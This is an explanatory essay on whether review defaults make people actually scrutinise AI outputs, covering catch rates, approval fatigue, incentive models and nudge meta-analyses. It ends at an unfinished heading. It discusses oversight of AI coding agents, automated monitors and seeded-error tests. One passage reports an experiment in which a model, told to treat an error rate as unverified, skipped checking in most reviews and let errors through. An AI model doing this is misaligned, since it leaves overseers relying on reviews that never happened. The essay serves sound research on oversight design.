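# How default settings affect whether people really check AI outputs

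## What a review default is and how scrutiny can be measured

Organisations that let AI systems make or propose decisions often assign people to check the results. A review default is the setting that decides whether a person checks an AI output when nobody has chosen either way. Under opt-out review, every output goes to a person unless someone switches the review off. Under opt-in review, outputs take effect without review unless someone asks for one. Opt-out review will usually produce more reviews, but it may not lead people to catch more errors, because a person can approve an output without reading it.

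Suppose an online shop uses an AI system to decide 10,000 refund claims a month, and the system gets 100 of them wrong. Some of these errors deny refunds to customers whose parcels never came, and others pay out on false claims. With opt-out review, every decision goes into a clerk's queue by default, and customers hear nothing until the clerk has closed the item, though a manager might switch review off for very small claims. With opt-in review, customers get the decision at once, and a clerk looks at it only if somebody asks. The shop could also set no default and require customers to tick either "have a person check this" or "no check needed" before they can submit the claim form.

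Under opt-in review, which errors are found depends on who requests the reviews. If customers make the requests, review will catch wrongly denied refunds but miss almost all wrongly paid ones, because a customer who was wrongly paid has no reason to ask for a second look.

The three arrangements can differ by a single sentence. In *Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing*, a randomised trial with 8,715 emergency-department patients, Montoy, Dow and Kaplan (2018) varied one line in the offer of a test. Some patients heard that they could tell staff if they wanted one (opt-in), some heard "Would you like a test today?" (no default), and some heard "You will be tested unless you decline" (opt-out). Acceptance was 43.8% under the opt-in wording, about 55% under the plain question and about 68% under opt-out. Such trials can answer the question about AI outputs only to a limited extent,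 because how well a review works may depend on how the person came to do it, whereas an HIV test works equally well however the patient came to take it.

### Settings that take effect inside the review

Once a refund decision is in front of the clerk, the review default has done its work and two other settings take over.

The verdict default is what happens to an output already under review if the reviewer does nothing or takes the easiest action. The shop's software might release the AI's decision after 48 hours, or hold it until the clerk acts. Cockpit designers call similar options management by exception and management by consent. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used a verdict default in a court simulation. The "default" in its title is a legal term for a ruling against a party who never responded to the suit. Participants each checked 12 cases against a list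 of legal requirements, with ten minutes per case. When time ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as "satisfied", the same answer a participant would have given after checking the requirement and finding it met.

The disagreement cost is the extra work of rejecting or changing an AI output compared with accepting it. Our clerk may need one click to confirm a refund decision, but a reason code, a written note and a supervisor's signature to reverse it. Pressure from managers can also make disagreement harder. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes Polish employment advisers who had the authority to override an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but whose local managers sometimes discouraged or forbade them from doing so. One way to make the work more equal is to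 ask for reasons whether the person accepts or rejects the output. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) rates a duty to give reasons for agreement or disagreement as probably the strongest safeguard against empty approval, but notes that nobody yet knows which forms of documentation improve decisions.

These settings are easy to confuse because organisations tend to change several at once. The coding agent Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before running commands or modifying files (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, though it at first left the mode opt-in for enterprise customers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). This removed the user's routine review and put an automated classifier in its place, so any difference in harm before and after reflects both changes.

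### Review without scrutiny

Scrutiny means examining an output closely enough to be able to notice an error in it. A log entry may show that a clerk opened and closed a refund claim, and so that a review took place, but it does not show whether the clerk scrutinized the output. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly warn that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

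Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without scrutiny. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, came across it in recruitment. Employers argued that human involvement was meaningful because hiring managers looked at AI-generated scores and chose candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates at all. This matters legally because the draft guidance in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) treats a decision without meaningful human involvement as solely automated.

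People rubber-stamp AI outputs for more than one reason. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, and it can occur on the first item of the day. The EDPS briefing cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. Effort decay is the fall in a reviewer's scrutiny as similar items accumulate. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Effort decay matters when choosing a review default because opt-out review is the setting that makes similar items accumulate. Defaults might also weaken scrutiny in other ways, but the explanations for these are theoretical.

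### Review rate and catch rate

Two quantities keep the number of reviews apart from their quality. The review rate is the share of faulty outputs that reach a human reviewer. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that reviewers stop or correct, among those that reach them. A fault must pass both stages to be caught, so

share of faulty outputs caught = review rate × catch rate.

This is the ordinary rule for conditional probability, and it holds regardless of the reviewers' psychology. Suppose the shop's clerks see everything under opt-out review and catch 14% of the faults. Under opt-in review, they see only a quarter of the faults and catch 60% of those.

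| | Wrong decisions | Reach a clerk | Clerk catches | Slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out review | 100 | 100 (100%) | 14 (14%) | 86 |
| Opt-in review | 100 | 25 (25%) | 15 (60%) | 85 |

The two settings catch almost the same share of faults, 14% and 15%. Opt-in review catches more faults overall if its catch rate is higher by a larger factor than its review rate is lower. Here its review rate is four times lower, so it breaks even at a catch rate of 4 × 14% = 56%. The example is invented, but the 14% is close to a real measurement. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, replaced one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and found that 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The 60% is not based on a comparable measurement, and it remains to be tested whether people reviewing a smaller, requested set of outputs do nearly that well. If they catch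 only 30%, opt-in review catches 7.5% of all faults, about half as many as opt-out review.

HIV screening in a Californian emergency department shows the same arithmetic outside AI. *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction* (White, Scribner and colleagues, 2012) compares two successive six-month periods, one opt-in and one opt-out. In the opt-in period, staff offered the test to 27.9% of eligible patients, 62.7% of those accepted, and 99.8% of those who accepted completed it, so 17.4% of eligible patients were tested. In the opt-out period, staff offered the test to 75.8%, but only 30.9% of those accepted and 74.6% of those who accepted completed it, so almost the same share, 17.5%, were tested even though the offer rate had nearly tripled. The study was not randomised, and the hospital also moved the offer from dedicated HIV testers to registration staff between the periods, so the default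 alone may not explain the drop in acceptance and completion.

The review rate counts only faulty outputs, so the share of all outputs reviewed can be a poor guide to it. If customers ask for a check on 500 of the shop's 10,000 decisions, clerks review 5% of all decisions, but those 500 may include 25 of the 100 wrong ones, which is a review rate of 25%. AI companies target reviews on a much larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates from Anthropic's disclosures that automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week and that people read about 50 of them, less than 0.01% of all the agents' activity. The review rate for seriously faulty activity could be far higher than that if the monitors are good at flagging it, or close to zero if they miss the same faults the agents do.

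The catch rate depends on which faults reach the reviewer as well as on the reviewer. A customer who asks for a check will usually say what went wrong, and a clerk who reads "the parcel never arrived" knows where to look. Obvious faults may also attract more requests than subtle ones. A high catch rate under opt-in review could reflect shorter queues, better information or easier faults. Only the first two would help with the errors that nobody asked about.

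### What approval and override rates leave open

Most organisations do not know their catch rate. They can use their decision logs to compute an approval rate (the share of reviewed outputs that people accept) and an override rate (the share of human decisions that depart from the system's recommendation).

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and interprets this high rate as a sign that many of them click reflexively. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 would be bad and users would reject 3,000. Those rejections could include all 100 bad requests or none of them. A user who rejected 3% of prompts at random would stop about three of the bad requests. A flawless reviewer would stop all 100 and still approve 99.9% of prompts, a higher rate than that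 of real users.

The algebra shows where the information goes missing. Write *f* for the share of outputs that are faulty, *C* for the catch rate and *F* for the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. Then

share rejected = *f* × *C* + (1 − *f*) × *F*.

The log shows what share of outputs people rejected. Even if the fault rate *f* is also known, the catch rate and the share of correct outputs rejected, *F*, remain unknown. If *f* is 0.1% and people reject 3% of all outputs, *F* is 2.9% if they catch every fault and 3.0% if they catch none. When faults are rare, the approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on how people treat correct outputs.

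Comparisons between approval rates are also hard to interpret, because people can reject an output without finding a fault in it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and interprets this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. This is plausible, but users may also reject a sound plan because they would like the work done differently.

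Override rates become informative once the machine's error rate is known, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring both in software security. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is catching none of them. More generally, the share of errors caught cannot exceed the share of outputs rejected divided by the share that are faulty. If 10% of outputs are faulty and reviewers reject 3%, they have caught at most 30% of the faulty ones. The EDPS briefing cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. To take two invented error rates, if the system misjudged one case in five, the officers corrected at most a quarter of its mistakes, but if it misjudged one in a hundred, they could have corrected all of them.

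A high override rate is not a good sign in itself either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions. Reviewers can make correct outputs wrong, and In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* summarises research finding that people tend both to over-rely and to under-rely on AI.

A single approval is also ambiguous. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when a person's initial view matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. Laboratory researchers partly avoid this problem by recording the person's judgement before showing the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them used this method. In the refund queue, reviewers would have to decide every claim from scratch, which would lose much of the time the AI system saves.

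### Time, seeded errors and later discoveries

Time per item can show that a reviewer did not scrutinise an output. If reading a claim and its photographs takes 40 seconds, a clerk who approves it in three has not scrutinised it. A long time is weaker evidence that the clerk did, because the clerk may have left the window open without reading. The benchmark also has to be set for each task. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case of the kind used in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, but four minutes would be unusually long for a small refund.

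Seeded errors, which are known faults placed among real items to see whether reviewers notice them, measure the catch rate directly. Pistillo and colleagues cite two precedents. American airport screeners see fictitious weapons projected onto their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the examiners know. The placement of the fault determines what the test measures. Anthropic put its dangerous command in front of each tester, which yields a catch rate. Pistillo and colleagues propose scattering flaws across all of an AI company's agent activity and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the people, which captures the review rate as well. This second kind of test is awkward to run under opt-in review, because a planted wrong decision takes effect unless someone objects, so the shop would need to use invented customers.

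A catch rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch 100% of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tests an AI system for rating teaching videos, experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, the shop's clerks would catch 44 of the 100 wrong refund decisions and flag 990 of the 9,900 correct ones. Planting few errors also makes the catch rate imprecise. If a shop plants 100 errors and its clerks catch 14, the true catch rate is known only to within about seven percentage points either way.

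Such tests can overstate or understate real detection. Pistillo and colleagues think they plausibly overstate it, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, and a fault planted to be clearly dangerous may be easier to spot than a natural one. But Anthropic's testers may have been less careful than usual, because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Seeding errors can also make reviewers more alert. The EDPS briefing notes that vigilance declines when errors are rare, and recommends projected threats partly because they keep screeners alert. A catch rate from a heavily seeded queue may therefore not hold once the seeding stops.

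An organisation unwilling to plant faults can track real ones as people find them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for samples of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed each item, what defects were found later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. An organisation can estimate both rates from such a log, but only for faults that somebody eventually finds. In the refund queue, customers wrongly denied a refund will complain and those wrongly paid will keep quiet, so the shop would learn much more about wrongful denials than about wrongful payments.

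## Theory: why a default can produce reviews without scrutiny

Opt-out review puts every output in front of a person, but whether that person examines it depends partly on why defaults influence people. *Partitioning default effects* (2011) gives three possible reasons: effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues call them ease, endorsement and endowment in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019).

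### Endorsement, ease and endowment

Endorsement means people take the preselected option as a recommendation from whoever set it up. Ease means keeping the option takes less effort than changing it. Endowment means people treat the option as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

In the refund shop, all three would help keep opt-out review switched on. A manager who could exempt small claims may assume head office had a reason for the setting, may not bother to look for the menu, and may feel that an exemption would give up a protection the shop already has.

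But when the clerk opens the claim, the AI's decision is also preselected. The clerk may assume that the shop would not use a system it distrusted, can avoid the trouble of disagreeing by approving, and sees the AI's decision as already in place. So the channels that bring outputs to the clerk also favour approving them. The preselected decision may influence the clerk more than ordinary advice would. In a laboratory experiment by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025), participants followed defaults more readily than equally informative advice.

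Researchers disagree about which channel matters most. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly each of 58 default studies triggered each channel. Designs that triggered endorsement or endowment had larger effects, while ease made no difference. They urge caution about the ease result because few studies varied how hard it was to switch away from the default. The preprint *Why Default Nudges Work* reports a randomised online test in which endowment drove the effect.

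Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues (2021), in *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, found evidence that people keep defaults because it is easy. They had 202 students make 12 choices each about how many of four risks to insure. The software preselected no insurance for some students and full insurance for others. Students who worked at their own pace covered 2.07 risks on average if they started from no insurance and 2.57 if they started from full insurance. Other students had to stay on each screen for 45 seconds, almost three times as long as the self-paced students took. Their averages were nearly the same, at 2.33 from no insurance and 2.26 from full insurance. The wait removed any gain from deciding quickly but didn't change the apparent recommendation or the starting point, so the gap among the self-paced students probably came from the effort of thinking.

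Ortmann and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which people think for as long as the expected improvement in their choice is worth the time. If even a little thinking isn't worth the time, they take whatever is preselected. In a review queue where approval is preselected, this means approving outputs without checking them. A shop could imitate the experiment by disabling the approve button for 45 seconds. But the students' own earnings depended on their choices, whereas a clerk who loses nothing by approving a wrong refund could spend the wait looking at something else.

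### Why inaction cannot supply attention

The central argument for doubting opt-out review has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A default takes effect when people do nothing.
2. Scrutiny is something that a reviewer has to do.
3. So a default can bring an output to a reviewer without bringing about any scrutiny of it.

When an employer enrolls someone in a pension by default, contributions leave the person's pay every month with no further effort. A default that sends a claim to a clerk for review works differently, because the clerk still has to make the effort to check it.

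The second premise follows from the definition of scrutiny. The conclusion is only that a default cannot guarantee scrutiny. Some people may be willing to check but never get round to asking, and for them the default removes an obstacle. Behlen, Himmler and Jäckle (2023), in *Defaults and effortful tasks*, describe something similar at a university where more students signed up for exams after registration became opt-out. In one degree programme, Behlen and colleagues found that students who had previously been willing to communicate with the university also prepared harder and were more likely to pass. Unresponsive students also signed up in greater numbers, but this had no effect on whether they passed.

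The first premise is easier to dispute, because endorsement depends on what people infer from a default. A clerk who sees that the shop sends every decision to a person may conclude that the AI makes mistakes and that the shop cares about them, which could lead the clerk to scrutinize the decisions.

Opt-out review can motivate scrutiny by showing what the organisation values, but quotas and one-click approval may convey the opposite. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Altmann and colleagues likewise found that people's readiness to accept a default depended on whether their interests matched those of the person setting it. A clerk with a quota of 60 claims an hour will probably infer that the organisation wants the queue cleared, and one who thinks the review exists to satisfy a regulator may infer that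 only the log matters.

### When checking is worth the reviewer's effort

A simple model shows how strong such a signal would have to be. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *k* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss the reviewer bears if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking in time and effort. A reviewer who weighs costs and benefits will check when

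*p* × *k* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the shop's AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, an error costs $500 and a check costs $2. Checking saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 = $4, more than the $2 it costs, so a clerk who bears the whole loss will check.

Under opt-in review, the clerk would also have to request the claim, perhaps by finding it in another system and filling in a form. If that costs a further $3, the total of $5 exceeds the $4 saved, and the clerk never requests it. Under opt-out review, the claim arrives anyway and the clerk checks it, so the default produces scrutiny as well as a record.

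But clerks rarely bear the whole loss. If this clerk bears a fifth of it, through complaints or a worse appraisal, checking saves the clerk only $0.80. Under opt-out review the claim still reaches the clerk, but the clerk loses least by clicking "approve" without checking it.

The review default therefore changes scrutiny only when checking is worth its own cost but not the added cost of asking. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens in a fairly narrow range of error probabilities:

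| Loss the clerk bears | No scrutiny under either setting | Scrutiny only under opt-out review | Scrutiny under both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 (all of it) | below 0.5% | 0.5% to 1.25% | above 1.25% |
| $100 (a fifth) | below 2.5% | 2.5% to 6.25% | above 6.25% |

For a clerk who bears a fifth of the loss, checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong at least 2.5% of the time, and it is actually wrong 1% of the time. The signal in the default would be enough only if it made the clerk believe errors are two and a half times as common as they are, or care two and a half times as much about each one. The clerk might not overestimate the error rate for long, because 99 in 100 claims in the queue turn out to be fine.

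The shop would want every claim checked, since it spends $2 to save $4. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this gap between the worker's interests and the institution's. In its illustrative case, getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Workers who are poor at finding errors may then hand tasks to the AI when the institution would be better off if they did the work themselves. A slight difference in speed can also be enough for one worker to do the whole task by hand and a slower colleague to pass on the AI's answer unchecked.

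The 80% in the example may be too high. Huang and colleagues calculated a comparable figure of about 9% for one clinician who diagnosed patients with AI help. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a difference of one case. The clinician was fully correct on 15 of 38 cases with the AI, and the AI alone was correct on 14. If *k* were 9%, a check would save less than 50 cents, even for a clerk who bore the entire $500.

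People may not calculate like this, but there is some reason to think that effort and stakes affect how much they check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a cost-benefit decision, and cites an experiment in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

### Why effort may fall as the AI improves

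As errors become rarer, each check is less likely to find one. If the shop's AI improved from a 1% error rate to 0.4%, a check would save $1.60, and even a clerk who bore the whole loss would stop checking. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, derived this kind of result from an earlier formal model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, observed that people reduced their effort when the AI's predictions were confident. The catch rate *k* may also fall along with the error rate *p*, because human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026).

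Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes expensive for the same reason. If the shop paid a bonus for every claim that ended with the right decision, most claims would earn it without a check. Checking raises the chance by only 0.8 percentage points, so the bonus would have to exceed $250 per claim to make $2 of effort worthwhile. If the AI were wrong 0.1% of the time, the bonus would have to exceed $2,500. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, managers may respond by relying entirely on the AI and accepting occasional failures, or by preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

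Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that a bonus of this simple kind must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes may grow more slowly, but any scheme that depends only on observed accuracy eventually needs unlimited payments. They propose planting errors and paying for each one caught. If the shop planted an error in 5% of claims, a bonus of just over $50 per catch would make checking worthwhile (0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2), however good the AI became. The scheme fails if clerks can tell planted errors from real ones, because they could then check only the claims that carry a bonus.

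Bonuses can also help only when a reviewer's inattention is a choice. A clerk who wants to find errors but misses them because of automation bias or effort decay may need a shorter queue or better evidence more than a bonus.

A busy queue also makes reviewers less likely to examine a given draft. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models reviewers who look briefly at each AI draft, judge how risky it is, and examine it only if the risk exceeds a threshold. This is the rule above rearranged as *p* > *c* / (*k* × *L*), where *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *k* is the effectiveness of review, and *L* is the loss from an error. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so a busy queue raises *c* and therefore the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33% when risky drafts became more common. Reviewers let more drafts through unexamined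 even though there were more errors to find, and when they did examine a draft, they spent less time on it than they had on equally risky drafts before.

Bartolucci and Vivo's argument extends to review defaults, although they do not compare them. Opt-out review sends people many more outputs to check, so unless the organisation adds reviewers, the level of risk at which reviewers start to look closely will tend to rise.

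### How much a checker should check

The model so far treats a check as something a reviewer either does or skips. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how many minutes of checking are worthwhile. He assumes that a reviewer searches a draft for a possible error and is as likely to find it in one minute as in the next, if it is there and still undiscovered. Long searches then bring diminishing returns. The best checking time is

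κ × ln(*q* / *q*†),

where *q* is the AI's error rate, κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and *q*† is the error rate below which checking does not pay. That break-even rate equals κ divided by the extra cost of an error that ships compared with one that the reviewer repairs. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that ships costs 600 minutes. The break-even rate is therefore 5/590, or about 0.85%. His formulas then give:

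| AI error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Errors shipped per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

Until the AI is good enough to go unchecked, improving it saves time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through, because the reviewer checks less, by just enough to cancel the improvement. A reviewer who catches 15% of errors can therefore be correctly weighing the time spent checking against the harm from missed errors. The exact cancellation depends on the assumed search pattern, and Lijo shows that it does not hold under others.

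His result on over-trust holds more generally. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate will never check more than a well-informed one and will often check less, which makes the work faster but less accurate. In the example, if the true error rate is above 8.5%, someone who believes the rate is a tenth of that saves about 12 minutes of visible working time per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting the time lost to extra errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes. This is another reason to care what people infer from a review default. If employees take opt-in review as a sign that the AI is safe to leave alone, they may check too little even when they do review a draft.

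Lijo tested part of the theory on AI reviewers. He had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check briefs containing nine financial figures, some with one planted error. He told it to count each line it looked up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When he gave it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either everything or nothing.

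He then told the model that 3% of drafts were wrong when the truth was 30%. It looked up about seven fewer lines per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Instructing it to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the brief, so all the misses came from failing to look. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. Since the prompt spelled out the costs, the model may also have done little more than the arithmetic it was given.

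### Who asks for a review, and about what

One possible advantage of opt-in review is that people may request it for the riskier outputs. Suppose that 9,000 of the shop's 10,000 claims are routine, with an error rate of 0.2%, and 1,000 are unusual, with an error rate of 8.2%. That makes 18 wrong decisions among the routine claims and 82 among the unusual ones. A clerk who bears the whole loss and can tell the two kinds apart will request review only for the unusual claims, and will catch about 66 of those 82 errors, or 80%.

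Under opt-out review, the same clerk receives all 10,000 claims. Checking a routine claim saves only $0.80, so the clerk clicks through those and examines only the unusual ones. The shop records ten times as many reviews, but the clerk again catches about 66 errors. The review rate rises from 82% to 100%, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 66%.

This depends on the clerk being able to see which claims are risky. If every claim looked the same, each would have a 1% chance of being wrong and the clerk would request no reviews, so opt-out review would catch 80 errors and opt-in review would catch none. Bartolucci and Vivo mention clues in the task, such as an unusual request, and clues in the draft, such as vague citations or missing calculations. Someone deciding whether to request a review may see only the clues in the task, whereas under opt-out review the reviewer can at least glance at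 both. Opt-in review should therefore work best where the AI's mistakes are predictable and worst where they look like its correct answers.

Defaults may also change who reviews. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review, in which people can decline an invitation, accept and do the work, or accept and shirk. Once AI makes shirking easy enough, less conscientious people who used to decline start accepting, so the pool of reviewers grows while average effort falls. Opt-out review could have a similar effect by bringing in people who would never have opted in.

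*Choosing to search* distinguishes self-selection, in which a default changes who reviews, from a reference effect, in which it changes how everybody searches. Self-selection alone would not affect the errors caught by willing reviewers, so the extra reviews would be wasteful but otherwise harmless. With a reference effect, a reviewer who would have examined a claim carefully on request might do so less carefully when the same claim arrives by default with an answer already filled in. Opt-out review could then lower the catch rate even among people who were willing to check.

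## Randomised trials of defaults outside AI

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested defaults in insurance, vaccination, charitable giving and hospital care. Most studies measure how many people end up with the preselected option. A few also record whether someone then did the work the option called for, and these are the most useful for judging how defaults affect human review.

### How much defaults change choices

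Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, with 73,675 participants. Opt-out raised uptake by an average of *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within the groups differ. For example, if the amounts people save follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.68 means that the average person under opt-out saves more than about 75% of people under opt-in do. For a yes-or-no choice, it is equivalent to uptake rising from 50% to about 81%. In the pooled studies of yes-or-no choices, uptake rose by an average of 27 percentage points.

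Individual results varied widely. Opt-out defaults significantly raised uptake in 46 of the 58 comparisons, made no significant difference in ten and lowered uptake in two. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, but they could explain little of it. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices, while laboratory and field studies did not differ detectably. The average effect is therefore a poor predictor for any new setting, including a review queue.

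Time pressure may explain some of the variation. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that defaults often fail when people deliberate at length. In one study they cite, 75% of parents chose a vaccine for their sons when they had to opt in, but only 52% did when they had to opt out. In their own four experiments on donations, some of which gave participants as little as two seconds to decide, defaults had a clear effect on quick decisions and little or none on slower ones. This fits the insurance experiment by Ortmann and colleagues, in which a 45-second wait removed the effect of the default. Two earlier studies had found that decision time made no difference, but even the quick deciders in them took about 20 seconds or longer.

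These results are mostly relevant to the verdict default. People are most likely to keep a preselected answer when they decide quickly, like a clerk who spends a few seconds on each refund claim.

### The dispute over publication bias

If journals prefer striking results, an average of published studies will be too high. This problem became the centre of a 2022 dispute about nudges. Nudges, such as defaults, change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues had pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of *d* = 0.43.

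Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with models that allow for unpublished results, and the average effect fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08.

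Neither reanalysis gives a corrected figure for defaults alone. The closest is Maier and colleagues' estimate for "structure" nudges, a category that includes defaults. Their correction lowered it from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. The data fitted "no effect" and "some effect" about equally well in the first analysis, and favoured some effect by roughly three to one in the second. They call the evidence undecided.

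Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their pessimism about nudges, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Both teams used trim and fill, a method that fills gaps in the pattern of published results by adding the studies that seem to be missing. It cut the average effect of nudges in general from 0.43 to 0.08, but raised the average for defaults from 0.68 to 0.80, because the missing studies seemed to be ones with large effects. This gives some support for treating defaults differently, though Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about their bias tests because the results vary so much.

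Other researchers doubt that a single average means much, even when corrected for publication bias. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) note that the largest food "nudge" in the Mertens data came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta, after which customers ate more of it. They find it implausible that such effects, or those of organ donor defaults, are zero. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues reply that publication bias also distorts estimates of how much studies differ, so a few extreme cases cannot settle the question.

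Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models therefore assume that many negative results went unpublished. Without that assumption, the average among positive results is 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This average excludes nudges that backfired, so it overstates the effect to expect from a new nudge.

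Later syntheses have not settled the size of the effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a pooled analysis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, in which nudges had an average effect of 0.27. This average fell to almost zero after correcting for small studies' tendency to report larger effects. Structure nudges had the highest average, at 0.40, but not reliably so. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the effect of defaults at 0.58, but this estimate is based on only 14 observations and has an interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

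The evidence for defaults is thus stronger than the evidence for nudges in general, though the estimate of 0.68 may be too high. Large randomised trials provide better evidence than any of these averages. The HIV testing trial found a gap of about 24 percentage points between opt-in and opt-out wording, and an even larger hospital trial, described below, found a gap of 27 points.

### Signing up and following through

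A default can change a person's recorded status without changing what anybody does afterwards. Pensions are a mild example. White, Jiang and Albarracín cite a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. But saving enough over a career also depends on later decisions, such as how much to contribute and whether to withdraw the money when changing jobs. *Emotion Beyond Bias* treats enrolment as a problem that one decision can solve and adequate saving as one that needs continued effort. A 36-percentage-point gain in enrolment could therefore produce a much smaller gain in retirement savings.

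The gap can be wider for organ donation. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe sign-up rates in the high nineties in opt-out countries, far above those in opt-in countries. But the opt-out rates count everyone who never objected, and an actual donation also requires a death in circumstances that allow a transplant and a hospital able to carry one out. White, Jiang and Albarracín cite policy research in which a switch to opt-out did not increase donations.

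They also describe an online experiment that separated the effect of a default from the effect of being asked. Participants imagined moving to a new state and decided whether to be donors there. 42% chose to be donors when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default and they had to pick an answer. Almost all the difference between the two defaults therefore came from the opt-in setting reducing the number of donors. If review works similarly, an organisation could get most of the extra reviews by making people choose between "have a person check this" and "no check needed". In the HIV trial, however, the plain question produced an acceptance rate about midway between the other two, so requiring a choice may not have the same effect on review.

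Medical screening requires the patient to do something after agreeing. In the Californian emergency department described earlier, staff offered HIV tests to nearly three times as many patients after the switch to opt-out, but the share who completed a test barely changed.

Prescribing defaults avoid this problem, because accepting the preselected option is enough to get the desired result. If the software fills in the generic version of a drug and the doctor leaves it alone, the patient gets the generic. Joe and colleagues cite research showing that such defaults have large effects on what doctors prescribe. In a review queue, the equivalent is filling in the AI's answer for the reviewer. The prescribing research is a reason to expect trained professionals to accept a preselected verdict, but we can learn little from it about whether they would examine the verdict first.

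### When the default is a consultation with an expert

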